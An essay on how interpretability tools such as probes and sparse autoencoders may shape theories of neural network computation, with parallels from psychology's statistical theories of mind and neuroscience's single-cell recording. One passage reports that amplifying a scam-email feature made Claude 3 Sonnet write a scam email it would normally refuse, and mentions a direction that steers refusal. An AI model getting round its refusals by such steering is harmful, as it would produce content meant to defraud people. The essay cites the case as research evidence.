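# How interpretability tools may shape theories of what neural networks compute

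## The tools, the theories and the question

Interpretability is the study of the insides of neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to inspect the trained network to find out how it works. They use a small set of shared tools, each of which rests on assumptions about what a network contains. It is therefore an open question how much researchers' beliefs about networks reflect the tools rather than the networks themselves.

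A case from 2024 shows how the question arises. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a tool called a sparse autoencoder on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. This tool can describe a network's internal states only as sums of "directions". In their report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, the researchers first set out the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. They then called this family of tools the natural approach "if one believes these hypotheses". Anthropic's leaflet for lay readers, *Unlocking AI understanding*, omits this condition and states that the method "uncovers the way that the model represents different concepts". The report's assumption therefore reads like a discovery in the leaflet. That may be harmless, because the assumption may be true.

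### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which are hidden units that each output a single number for a given input. If a layer had three neurons that output 1.2, 3 and 1.6 on a certain sentence, the list (1.2, 3, 1.6) would be the layer's activation on that sentence. Researchers also use "activation" for a single neuron's output. Real layers work the same way but have thousands of neurons.

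A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each of these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The sentence above then scores 0.72 + 0 + 1.28 = 2, and another sentence, with the activation (0, 3, 0), scores 0. If French sentences score high and all others score close to zero, a researcher will say that the layer represents "French" along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). It is called a direction because the three numbers fix a point in space, the three weights fix an arrow, and the score measures how far the point lies along the arrow. A single neuron is also a direction. For example, the weights (0, 1, 0) pick out the second neuron.

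The activation can also be rebuilt from its directions. Let "is a question" have the direction (0, 1, 0). A sentence that is French to strength 2 and a question to strength 3 has the activation 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 3, 1.6), as before. Researchers call the parts of such a sum features, though they disagree on what a feature is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also affects what the network does with it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use it for the concept itself, as something present in the input.

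A third feature, "is about cooking", could lie along (0.8, 0, −0.6). This arrow is at right angles to the other two, so the three features do not interfere with one another. But the first neuron now has a high output both for French sentences and for sentences about cooking. It is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A fourth feature would have to overlap with at least one of the others, because three dimensions hold only three arrows at right angles to one another. A strong presence of one feature would then also look like a weak presence of another. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks store more features than they have neurons, along overlapping directions, despite this interference. It would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the three-feature layer shows, so Barez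 and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as unproven.

### What the tools take in and give out

To make a probe, a researcher collects a network's activations on many inputs and labels each one, for instance as French or not French. The researcher then trains a small model to predict the label from the activation alone and scores its predictions on new inputs. In the most common version, the linear probe, the small model is just a direction with a cut-off point. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares linear probes to "thermometers" inserted into the hidden layers. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows a weakness, since a thermometer gives a single reading even for a bath that is hot at one end and cold at the other. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network ever uses it, because later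 layers may ignore it.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given activation. The researcher supplies two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", along with a place in the network and a way to measure the output. They then run the network on the first input, replace the activation at the chosen place with the one from the second, let the rest of the calculation proceed, and measure how far the answer has moved from Paris towards Rome. Repeating this at many places produces a map of where the swap changes the answer.

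A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second model, trained on a very large set of activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training also produces the list. The result is thousands or millions of directions and, for every activation, a record of which few are present and how strongly. The directions have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a direction scores highest and proposes one, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

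*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers have to choose which aspect of a network to analyse (its neurons, directions or circuits) before they can analyse it, and that even methods that need no labels involve such a choice.

### Two theories

The theory that goes with probes and sparse autoencoders is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions, whose strengths add up. Much confusion comes from switching between its strong and weak versions. In the strong version, all features are directions, which is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent because a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. In the weak version, only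 some features are directions, which is very hard to refute because anyone faced with a counterexample can answer that it was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making such a claim to specify one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset, and to state whether the network uses the feature or whether it can merely be read from the activations.

Activation patching is associated with the theory of localised circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task, and the theory holds that these subsets are small enough to study by themselves. An ideal circuit would be small, necessary (the network fails at the task without it) and sufficient (it does the task with the rest of the network disabled). According to Barez and colleagues, real circuits rarely meet all these conditions at once and typically account for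 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Activation patching does little to reveal this. A researcher who keeps every place where swapping activations had an effect above some threshold will get a list of places, whether the network does the task only there or also relies on small contributions from many others.

### Three claims about tools

People who worry that tools drive theories may mean any of three things: that a researcher gets the idea for a theory from a tool, that a tool detects only what fits its assumptions, or that a community believes a theory because all its members use the same tool. The first is a claim about a person's thinking, the second about an instrument and the third about a group, so evidence for one may not support the others.

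The claim about origins is historical, so the evidence for or against it lies in drafts, letters, recollections and dates. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed a general version, the tools-to-theories heuristic, in which scientists turn their tools for analysing data into theories of what they study. The claim gains support if the idea resembles the tool and came after it, and loses support if the idea is older. For linear features, the dates give evidence both ways. Researchers reported in 2013 that the difference between a network's vectors (lists of numbers) for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", about a decade before anyone ran sparse autoencoders on language models. Anthropic's researchers also reasoned from the hypothesis to the tool, and Barez and colleagues describe the whole field as working this way, with core hypotheses that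 lack rigorous proof but have shaped the choice of methods. On the other hand, sparse autoencoders descend from methods that neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers developed in the 1990s, long before Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out the superposition hypothesis in 2022. The mathematics of summing a few vectors from a long list therefore already existed, but only a record of how Elhage and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis could settle whether they took it from there.

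The claim about detection is the easiest to test, because testing it doesn't require knowing researchers' histories. A researcher can run the tool on a network whose workings are known and do not fit the tool's assumptions. They can also run a null test, in which there is nothing to find, to see whether the tool produces a finding anyway, or analyze the same network with a second tool that makes different assumptions. Some evidence already supports the claim. Barez and colleagues note that tools of the sparse-autoencoder family can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so interpretable features are poor evidence of superposition. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, objects that the most popular methods "look only for straight lines", while networks often represent concepts as curved shapes.

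A researcher's choice of concept can mislead in the same way. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When Nanda and colleagues instead trained probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the black and white probes might have concluded that the network does not represent the board linearly.

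Interpretability tools can still provide evidence against the theories they assume. A linear probe can fail, and its failure is informative. In Lee and colleagues' survey, the relation between a country and its capital is linear in two language models, but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not. A sparse autoencoder is less informative in this way because it returns a list of directions whatever the network is like, and the main warning of a bad fit is the error in reconstructing the activations. Even so, curved structure leaves traces in the list. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares the directions to the blind men of the proverb, who each touch one part of an elephant. A researcher may be able to recover the whole structure by examining the directions in groups.

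The effect of tools on a theory's acceptance is the hardest to establish, because a theory also spreads when it is true. Lee and colleagues searched for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted a sample of the literature by how each paper uses the hypothesis. Nearly forty papers assume it to justify linear tools, eleven offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, and two test it statistically (a few papers fall under more than one heading). One would expect this pattern if people believed the theory because their tools need it, but one would expect roughly the same in any young field that has found a useful working assumption, and interpretability as a whole grew quickly in those years.

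Better evidence would come from comparing groups. The claim would gain support if researchers who study the same networks with other tools doubt the theory, and lose support if they come to believe it too. It would also help to know how a tool's users respond to counterexamples. The signs so far are mixed but encouraging on the whole. After Engels and colleagues published work on features that need more than one dimension, Anthropic's researchers conceded in a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread that some of their writing had been unclear, and reconsidered what a linear representation should be. Other groups have moved further away. Goodfire has built a research programme on curved structure, and Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, returned to studying single neurons, which most of the field had given up on.

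Even if all three claims were true of linear features, the theory could still be right. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that where the parts of a network communicate through linear operations, features have to be directions that stay the same from one context to another. In that case, the tools assume directions because the networks contain them. Critics also cannot refute the theory by showing that its supporters see networks through their own concepts, because the same is true of every theory. Philosophers call an observation *theory-laden* if it depends on assumptions the observer already holds. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the term to explanations of networks in general, because the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with.

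A tool's assumptions can prevent its results from counting as evidence. If a sparse autoencoder would have returned directions from any network, then the fact that it returned directions from Claude 3 Sonnet is no reason to believe that Claude 3 Sonnet represents concepts that way. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened one of these directions, a feature connected with scam emails, the model drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. Anthropic inferred that such features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. The model could have continued to refuse, so the result is evidence, but only that this direction affects what the model does. Barez and colleagues make the same point about a direction that other researchers found for refusal, which can steer a model towards or away from refusing and still be only one of several structures,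 some perhaps curved, through which the model represents refusal.

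## How statistics and computers became theories of mind

Psychology has the best-known example of scientists turning their tools into theories. Between about 1940 and 1955, American experimental psychologists adopted statistical tests as their standard way of drawing conclusions from data. Over the following decades, many came to describe the mind as a statistician, and later as a computer, which by then was also standard laboratory equipment. Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *From Tools to Theories* that the statistical theories came from the statistical tools.

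He argues that scientists who use a tool every day draw new metaphors and concepts from it for the thing they study, and that their colleagues are more likely to accept the resulting theory if they use the tool too. Discovery can happen without acceptance. For instance, a scientist might take an idea from a tool that nobody nearby uses and fail to convince anyone.

Gigerenzer counts as a tool anything that scientists use to evaluate theories, including clocks and rules of logic, but nearly all his evidence comes from statistics. He argues that scientists sometimes find new theories in the methods they already use to test old ones. He was opposing two standard accounts of where theories come from. One is that scientists generalise from their data. The other, which the philosopher Karl Popper defended, is that they guess, and that logic cannot explain how.

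Psychologists adopted statistical inference long after statisticians had invented it. R. A. Fisher's methods and the rival methods of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson date from the 1920s, but experimental psychologists took little interest before 1940. By the early 1950s, half the psychology departments at leading American universities taught Fisher's methods and required graduate students to learn statistical inference. By 1955, more than 80 per cent of the experimental articles in leading journals relied on it. This delay helps to test what inspired theories of the mind as a statistician. They should have appeared before the Second World War if the mathematics alone was enough, but in the 1950s if daily use matters.

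### Detecting a signal

From the early nineteenth century, psychologists used the idea of a threshold to explain when a person can detect a stimulus, such as a faint tone. In this account, a person hears a tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, and can tell two tones apart if their effects differ by more than a fixed amount. The psychologist Edward Titchener took these smallest noticeable differences to be the elements of the mind, and counted about 44,000 of them.

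Neyman and Pearson had been working on how a statistician should choose between two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that a drug does nothing and the other is that it lowers blood pressure by ten points. The statistician divides the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and compares this ratio with a cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, the statistician approves fewer drugs that don't work but misses more that do, and so sets the cut-off by weighing the harm each error would cause.

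*A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) likens a person looking for a faint light to a statistician testing hypotheses. In this model, the senses produce a quantity that varies at random but tends to be higher when the light is there. The mind computes how probable that quantity is with and without the light, compares the ratio of the two probabilities with a criterion, and answers yes or no. The statistician's two errors became "misses" and "false alarms". Tanner later called the model a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and according to Gigerenzer, his unpublished flow charts included a drawing of a small statistician working in the brain.

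This became signal detection theory, whose great advantage is that it separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who each study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from a set of 50. Participant A accepts 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones, while Participant B accepts 98 per cent of the old faces and 50 per cent of the new ones. A gets 84 per cent of the answers right and B gets 74 per cent, so A seems to have the better memory.

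According to signal detection theory, however, A and B have equally good memories, and B is just readier to say yes. The theory assumes that the familiarity of new faces follows a bell curve, and that the familiarity of old faces follows another one, higher up the scale. The distance between the two averages measures memory, in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's spread). In any bell curve, 84 per cent of cases lie above a point one standard deviation below the average, and 16 per cent lie above a point one standard deviation over it. A's criterion must therefore lie one standard deviation below the average old face and one above the average new face, which puts the averages two standard deviations apart. B's criterion lies two standard deviations below the average old face and exactly at the average new face, so the distance between the averages is the same.

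The theory also led psychologists to ask how people set their criterion and how an experimenter could shift it, questions that made no sense if detection depended on a fixed threshold. They began to record false alarms and misses separately, which Gigerenzer believes was uncommon before. The new theory did not come from new data. Tanner and Swets conceded that it "appears to be inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data", then criticised the form of those data.

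It is less clear that they found the theory in the statistics psychologists used every day. The Association for Psychological Science's short profile *John Swets* traces the idea to radar experts of the Second World War, who also had to pick out faint signals from noise. In a companion paper, *The human use of information*, Tanner and Swets (1954) took their model from an existing mathematical theory of signal detectability and, more generally, from the theory of statistical decisions. The tool was therefore statistical, as Gigerenzer holds, but it may have reached psychology through engineering. Tanner (1961) did argue directly from the way researchers summarise data. They report an observer's answers as percentages and treat these as estimates of probabilities. He reasoned that the observer's task therefore involves a probability of error, and that decision theory can handle such tasks.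 But he wrote this seven years after the theory appeared, so it may be a justification rather than a record of how he reached it.

Half of the theory was also much older. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed that sensations vary at random around a true value, an idea he adapted from Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on errors in physical measurement. *Rediscovering the Past* (1994) credits Fechner with the first theory to apply Gauss's ideas to human judgement, and treats the willingness to say yes as a later embellishment. This history makes the break of the 1950s less sharp than Gigerenzer suggests, but it also supports his argument, because Fechner turned a tool for handling measurement error into a theory of sensation.

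### Finding a cause

Gigerenzer's other main case is a theory of how people decide what caused something. In Europe, Albert Michotte had studied this by showing people moving dots. When one dot reached another and the second moved off, people saw the first one launch it. Michotte thought they perceived the cause without inferring it. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied children's explanations, distinguished 17 kinds of causality.

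In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes by the same method as experimental psychologists, Fisher's analysis of variance. It splits the variation in a set of results into parts due to different possible causes. Suppose Ann gives a comedian 9 out of 10. If her three friends also give him a 9, and all four give a second comedian a 3, the ratings differ only between comedians, and the first comedian's act explains Ann's rating. If Ann gives both comedians a 9 and her friends give both a 3, the ratings differ only between people, and the explanation is that Ann is easily amused. Real ratings also vary for no apparent reason, so the researcher checks whether the differences between groups are large compared with this leftover variation. Kelley thought people do something like this without being aware of it.

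By then about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology used analysis of variance. Social psychologists accepted the theory quickly, and Kelley and a colleague later reported more than 900 references to it within a decade.

Gigerenzer finds the "fingerprints" of analysis of variance in the research that followed. The method needs repeated observations, so experimenters gave people information about how often events occurred, which had played no part in Michotte's or Piaget's work. Piaget's 17 kinds of causality shrank to the one the method handles. Psychologists also began to treat causes as something people infer from data rather than something they see.

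These changes make Kelley's theory harder to test than signal detection theory. Someone who receives only a summary of who laughed at which comedian can do little except compare frequencies. Answers that agree with the theory are therefore weak evidence about how the same person finds causes in everyday life, where they can also watch one thing push another or use what they know about how things work.

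### Two theorists who came too early

If Gigerenzer is right, we would expect that psychologists before the 1950s rarely thought of the mind as a statistician, and rejected the idea when someone proposed it. He looked for the strongest exceptions and found two.

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied how people judge the size and shape of objects from unreliable cues. In the late 1930s he stopped using a measure he had invented and began to analyse his results with correlations, which express how closely two quantities vary together. In the 1940s he began to describe the perceiver as "an intuitive statistician" who unconsciously correlates cues with objects. He changed his tool before his theory, which fits the part of the thesis about discovery.

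The reaction of Brunswik's colleagues fits the claim about acceptance. Correlation was the favourite method of a rival camp, which studied differences between people and did few experiments. Ernest Hilgard, rejecting Brunswik's approach, wrote that "Correlation is an instrument of the devil". Brunswik died before the idea of the intuitive statistician caught on, and when it did, experimental psychologists based it on their own significance tests.

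Brunswik may also have failed because his readers did not understand the analogy, which by Gigerenzer's account took him several years to state clearly. The case of Fritz Heider helps test this explanation. Heider suggested in 1958 that people find causes by a process like factor analysis, another method of the rival camp, and experimental psychologists ignored the suggestion. Kelley, who credited Heider with inspiring him, replaced factor analysis with analysis of variance and won people over within a few years. The two proposals were not identical, and Kelley may simply have worked his out better, but we are unlikely to find a historical case much closer to a controlled comparison.

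The other exception is Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 published a model of how people compare two stimuli. Each stimulus produces a sensation that varies along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. Gigerenzer calls the model formally equivalent to signal detection theory. But neither Thurstone nor his followers described a mind that weighs the consequences of errors and sets a criterion. When the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reviewed the model fifty years later, he found it hard to believe that Thurstone had shown no awareness of such a small step. Gigerenzer concludes that psychologists had to become familiar with statistical decisions before they could see the mathematics as a description of the mind.

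Thurstone's choice of task may explain the omission just as well. His observers compared two things at a time and could pick whichever seemed greater, so they hardly needed a criterion. Observers do need one when they get a single stimulus and have to say yes or no, as in Tanner and Swets's theory, because they must decide how strong a sensation has to be for a yes. If the task does explain the omission, method still influenced theory, but through experimental design rather than statistics.

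### Habits that came with the tools

When scientists turn a tool into a theory of mind, they also carry over the way they use it. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century trusted their theories and used significance tests to reject suspect observations, whereas twentieth-century psychologists trusted their observations and used the tests to reject theories. Gigerenzer points out that if Kelley had lived among those astronomers, he would have used much the same mathematics to describe a mind that starts from its expectations and checks the data against them.

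Gigerenzer's main example of such a habit is the belief that statistics gives exactly one right answer to every problem. Psychology textbooks mixed Fisher's ideas with those of Neyman and Pearson and presented them as a single method, although the two sides disagreed bitterly. Gigerenzer believes the same attitude entered research on human reasoning, and he illustrates this with a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

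A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was blue. In that city, 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. In a test under similar conditions, the witness names the right colour 80 per cent of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

The median answer was .80, while Tversky and Kahneman's was .41. Out of every 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of these blue. The other 85 are green, and the witness would call 17 of these blue. So only 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls blue are blue, which is .41. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people neglect base rates, which here means how common each kind of cab is.

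This calculation assumes that a cab in an accident is like a cab picked at random from the city. A statistician who sees no reason to assume this might initially treat the two colours as equally likely. The witness would then call 40 out of 50 blue cabs blue, and 10 out of 50 green ones, so 40 of the 50 cabs called blue would be blue, a probability of .80. Neyman and Pearson's theory gives answers between .28 and .82, depending on how far the witness's criterion shifted between the accident and the test. The problem therefore has several defensible answers, including the supposedly mistaken .80.

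Even odds are a strange assumption for someone who has just read that 85 per cent of the cabs are green, so Tversky and Kahneman's answer remains the most natural one. But Gigerenzer needs to show only that the answer depends on assumptions outside the problem, and he does. His explanation of why they overlooked this is less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman judged people by Bayes's rule, the formula behind the .41, whereas psychologists analysed their own data with a mixture of Fisher's methods and those of Neyman and Pearson. Gigerenzer calls this a double standard, but it also means that the tool itself did not become the theory. At most, the belief that every problem has one right answer passed from the tool to the theory, and people can pick up that belief in any school mathematics class.

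Gigerenzer has better evidence about a related habit, treating probability as if it had only one meaning. In studies of confidence, people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were of each answer. When they said they were 100 per cent certain, they were right about 80 per cent of the time, which psychologists called overconfidence. He and two colleagues asked the same kind of questions, but after every 50 they also asked people how many they thought they had got right. Judged by these estimates, 80 to 90 per cent of participants were not overconfident, although they went straight back to overrating their single answers. A researcher who thinks that confidence in one answer and the frequency of right answers are the same quantity has no reason to ask about both, and so would miss the difference between them.

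### The mind as a computer

*Mind as Computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) extended the argument from statistics to the computer. This case is easier to check because Herbert Simon, one of the people involved, replied. Simon and Allen Newell were early champions of the theory that thinking consists of processing symbols as a computer program does.

Simon learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Newell then developed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. In a 1958 article they described it partly as a device for proving theorems and partly as an explanation of how people solve such problems. As with signal detection theory, the kind of data changed too. Researchers now experimented on a program and could compare its intermediate results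 with transcripts of people thinking aloud.

Some features of the computer passed directly into the theory. Computers of the time performed one operation after another, and Simon wrote that it was therefore "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". Programming habits also passed into the theory. Programmers learn to write subroutines, the self-contained pieces of a program, so that none depends on the inner workings of another. Programs can run without this isolation, but it makes them easier for people to read and correct. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) point out in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* that the psycholinguist Willem Levelt built the same isolation into his 1989 model of speech. Critics later attacked this part of the model.

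Simon's letters appear in a later chapter by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. He liked the thesis ("right on!") but found their case "a bit too one-sided". He wrote that he and Newell had already been studying how people in organisations process information, and that without that background they would have been as blind to the idea as the engineers were. In his account, the idea of thinking as information processing led them to use the computer, which then made the idea concrete. He also objected to the word "metaphor", because he regarded a program that simulates thought as a theory in the same sense as a set of equations in physics.

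If people and computers resemble each other, one reason may be that engineers modelled the early machines on people doing sums. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony organized a hierarchy of people to calculate mathematical tables. The 70 or 80 unskilled workers at the bottom only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage designed his mechanical computers to replace such workers.

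The evidence about acceptance comes mostly from Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. Its co-founder George Miller was enthusiastic about the new psychology, and the centre owned a computer. But in a typical week in 1965–66 the computer ran for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance, and by 1969 the centre had still not used it to simulate thinking. Simon agreed that psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers had slowed acceptance of his theory. Between 1967 and 1975, the US National Institute of Mental Health increased the share of its cognitive research grants that included money for computing from 15 to 46 per cent. Simon estimated that the number of active researchers in his line of work doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979.

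These figures show that the tool and the theory spread together, but not that the tool caused the theory to spread. Nobody can test a theory written as a program without a working computer, so Harvard's psychologists could have fully accepted the theory and still produced no simulations. Computing budgets may also have risen partly because researchers who already accepted the theory needed machines to work on it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give much of the credit to personal computers, but the Apple II went on sale only in 1977, when most of the period in Simon's estimate had passed. Familiarity with the tool may help people accept a theory, but it isn't always necessary. In Gigerenzer and Sturm's own account, the philosopher Hilary Putnam compared the mind to software in the 1960s, and the idea soon had great influence among philosophers, who had no laboratory computers.

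### A circle, and a way out of it

Gigerenzer and Sturm warn that testing can become circular when scientists take a theory from a tool and then test it with the kinds of data that the tool favours. They do not claim that this always happens, but they know of no general procedure that prevents it. They recommend that scientists study past cases and keep track of where their concepts came from.

Scientists can sometimes escape this circularity using the data that the theory itself introduced, as signal detection theory shows. Participant A in the face experiment accepted 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones. Suppose the experimenter now pays A for every old face recognised, and A says yes more readily, accepting half of the new faces. If signal detection theory is right, A will accept about 98 per cent of the old faces.

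Suppose instead that only old faces can cross a memory threshold, and that A guesses whenever a face falls short of it. The original figures imply that 81 per cent of old faces cross the threshold and that A guesses yes to 16 per cent of the rest, which brings the total to 84 per cent. If A starts saying yes to half of the faces that fall short, the total rises to only about 90 per cent. Finding 90 per cent rather than 98 would be good evidence against signal detection theory.

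Tanner and Swets tested the predictions of signal detection theory from the beginning. *The human use of information* reported two experiments, which found that observers tended towards the choices that would earn them the most. The theory has since spread to research on memory, eyewitness testimony and medical diagnosis, and researchers in many fields now use its measures as tools for analysing their data. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they cannot avoid theory by counting correct answers instead, because that measure has its own hidden assumptions about how people decide.

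### One table of correlations, two theories of intelligence

In the cases so far, theorists supposed that the mind carries out the same procedure as the tool. With factor analysis, researchers instead took the tool's *results* to be things in the mind. *How to Explain Behavior?* (Gigerenzer, 2020) describes how factor analysis inspired psychologists to think of personality as a set of factors, such as the "Big Five". Interpretability is closer to this case, because many researchers think that the directions a sparse autoencoder returns are the model's own, although nobody thinks that a language model runs a sparse autoencoder on itself.

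Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations between tests and looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain them. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding up the products gives the correlation between the tests.

Suppose there are four tests, in vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and geometry. The two verbal tests correlate at .68, as do the two mathematical tests, and each verbal test correlates with each mathematical test at .32. Both of the following descriptions fit these correlations.

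| Test | General ability | Verbal versus mathematical | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | .71 | .42 | .80 | .20 |
| Reading | .71 | .42 | .80 | .20 |
| Arithmetic | .71 | −.42 | .20 | .80 |
| Geometry | .71 | −.42 | .20 | .80 |

The first two columns describe people as having more or less general ability, plus a leaning towards words or towards mathematics. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their numbers in each column and add the products. For vocabulary and reading, .71 × .71 + .42 × .42 is about .50 + .18 = .68. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the second product is negative, so the sum is .50 − .18 = .32. The last two columns describe people as having two separate abilities, but they give the same correlations: .80 × .80 + .20 × .20 = .68 for vocabulary and reading, and .80 × .20 + .20 × .80 = .32 for vocabulary and arithmetic.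 The two descriptions reproduce every correlation equally well, and would do so however many people took the tests.

This is because turning the factors in one description by 45 degrees gives the factors in the other. If we plot each person's scores on the first pair of factors as a point, we get the second pair by drawing new axes at an angle and leaving the points where they are, which statisticians call rotation. The correlations depend only on the points, so they cannot show which axes are right.

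Psychologists drew opposite conclusions from this kind of data. Charles Spearman, who invented factor analysis in Britain in the early twentieth century, believed in a single general intelligence that contributes to every mental test. In the 1930s Thurstone, who proposed the 1927 model, argued for several separate abilities. He rotated the axes until each test had high loadings on as few factors as possible, as in the last two columns. This makes the factors easy to name, but the criterion was Thurstone's choice and did not follow from the data.

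The table does rule out some theories. If the tests had only general ability in common, no set of loadings would produce the pattern of .68 and .32. A loading of .71 on each test, for example, would make all the correlations about .50. A defender of general intelligence therefore has to add something like the second factor. But finding a general factor doesn't show that the tests have a single common cause. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the usual method of extracting factors starts with one on which every test has a positive loading.

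A psychologist needs evidence from outside the table to choose between the two descriptions. For example, if a course in arithmetic improved people's geometry but not their vocabulary, that would favour separate abilities.

### How far the thesis goes

Gigerenzer chose cases in which tools had become theories. He needed such cases to show that this happens at all, but they can't show how often it does. Many tools never become theories. Gigerenzer and Sturm mention the simple weights used in early experiments on touch and the clocks that measured reaction times, neither of which inspired a theory of mind. They have no rule for predicting which tools will, so the thesis explains past theories better than it predicts new ones.

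A fairer sample would include all the theories of a period, whatever their origin. Gentner and Grudin, in *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, came closer by collecting metaphors for the mind from the journal *Psychological Review* from the 1890s onwards. In the early years, psychologists mostly compared the mind to spaces and living beings, but these comparisons later declined. This change fits Gigerenzer's thesis, but it also fits the simpler idea that people compare the mind to whatever technology impresses them. The philosopher John Searle, for example, recalled hearing as a child that the brain was a telephone switchboard, which psychologists never used as a research tool. Gigerenzer answers that psychologists took up the computer more readily than the hologram, perhaps partly because they used computers in their research. That may be right, but computers also do far more of the things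 that minds do than holograms do.

Gigerenzer applies his thesis only to a particular group of theories from the three or four decades before he wrote. He says it does not cover all theories of the mind, let alone all of science. He also does not think that a theory is bad because it came from a tool. One of his examples ends in physics. Astronomers used the bell curve to handle errors in measuring the position of a star. In the nineteenth century Adolphe Quetelet, who had trained as an astronomer, applied it to society, treating the average man as the star's true position and actual people as the errors. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann then reasoned that the molecules of a gas might behave like Quetelet's people, unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers. Physicists still use the theory of gases, although few people now believe in Quetelet's average man.

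## How recording instruments shaped theories of the brain

The psychologists Gigerenzer studied based theories on their methods of analysing data. In neuroscience, instruments also limit which data researchers can collect. For much of the twentieth century, researchers usually had to record nerve cells in a living brain one at a time, and many came to believe that individual cells represent individual things. Later instruments recorded many cells at once, and theories about groups of cells became more widely accepted. This is the closest historical parallel to interpretability, because researchers in both fields try to explain what a large network does by measuring its parts.

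### One cell at a time

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist David Hubel developed a tungsten electrode, a fine metal needle that picks up the electrical impulses of a single cell. Researchers had been using glass micropipettes, which made it hard to record steadily from one cell, according to The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light*. In 1958 Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from cats' visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes signals from the eyes.

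David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel planned to extend the work of Stephen Kuffler, who had found that cells in the retina respond well to small spots of light. Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that they projected spots into cats' eyes for about a month and the cortical cells hardly responded. Then, while they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot on it, a cell fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded only when the line fell within a narrow range of angles.

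The electrode made this discovery possible, but nothing about it suggested that a cell might respond to lines. If anything, the equipment was misleading, because the projector came from retinal experiments and was suited to studying cells that respond to spots. Hubel and Wiesel also spent months making sure that the effect was not an optical artefact.

The method probably had more influence on what Hubel and Wiesel left out. In his earlier recordings, Hubel had found many cortical cells that he could not influence at all, and he and Wiesel first wrote up only the cells they thought they could understand. Researchers who test cells one at a time and report the ones with clear preferences will leave out any cells that work only in combination.

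Hubel and Wiesel explained their results with a hierarchy. A "simple" cell might respond to a line in one place because it receives signals from a row of cells that each respond to a spot. A "complex" cell, which responds to a line at a particular angle anywhere within a small area, might receive signals from many simple cells that respond to lines at that angle. The hierarchy could have further stages, with cells that respond to corners, then hands, then a particular person, such as one's grandmother.

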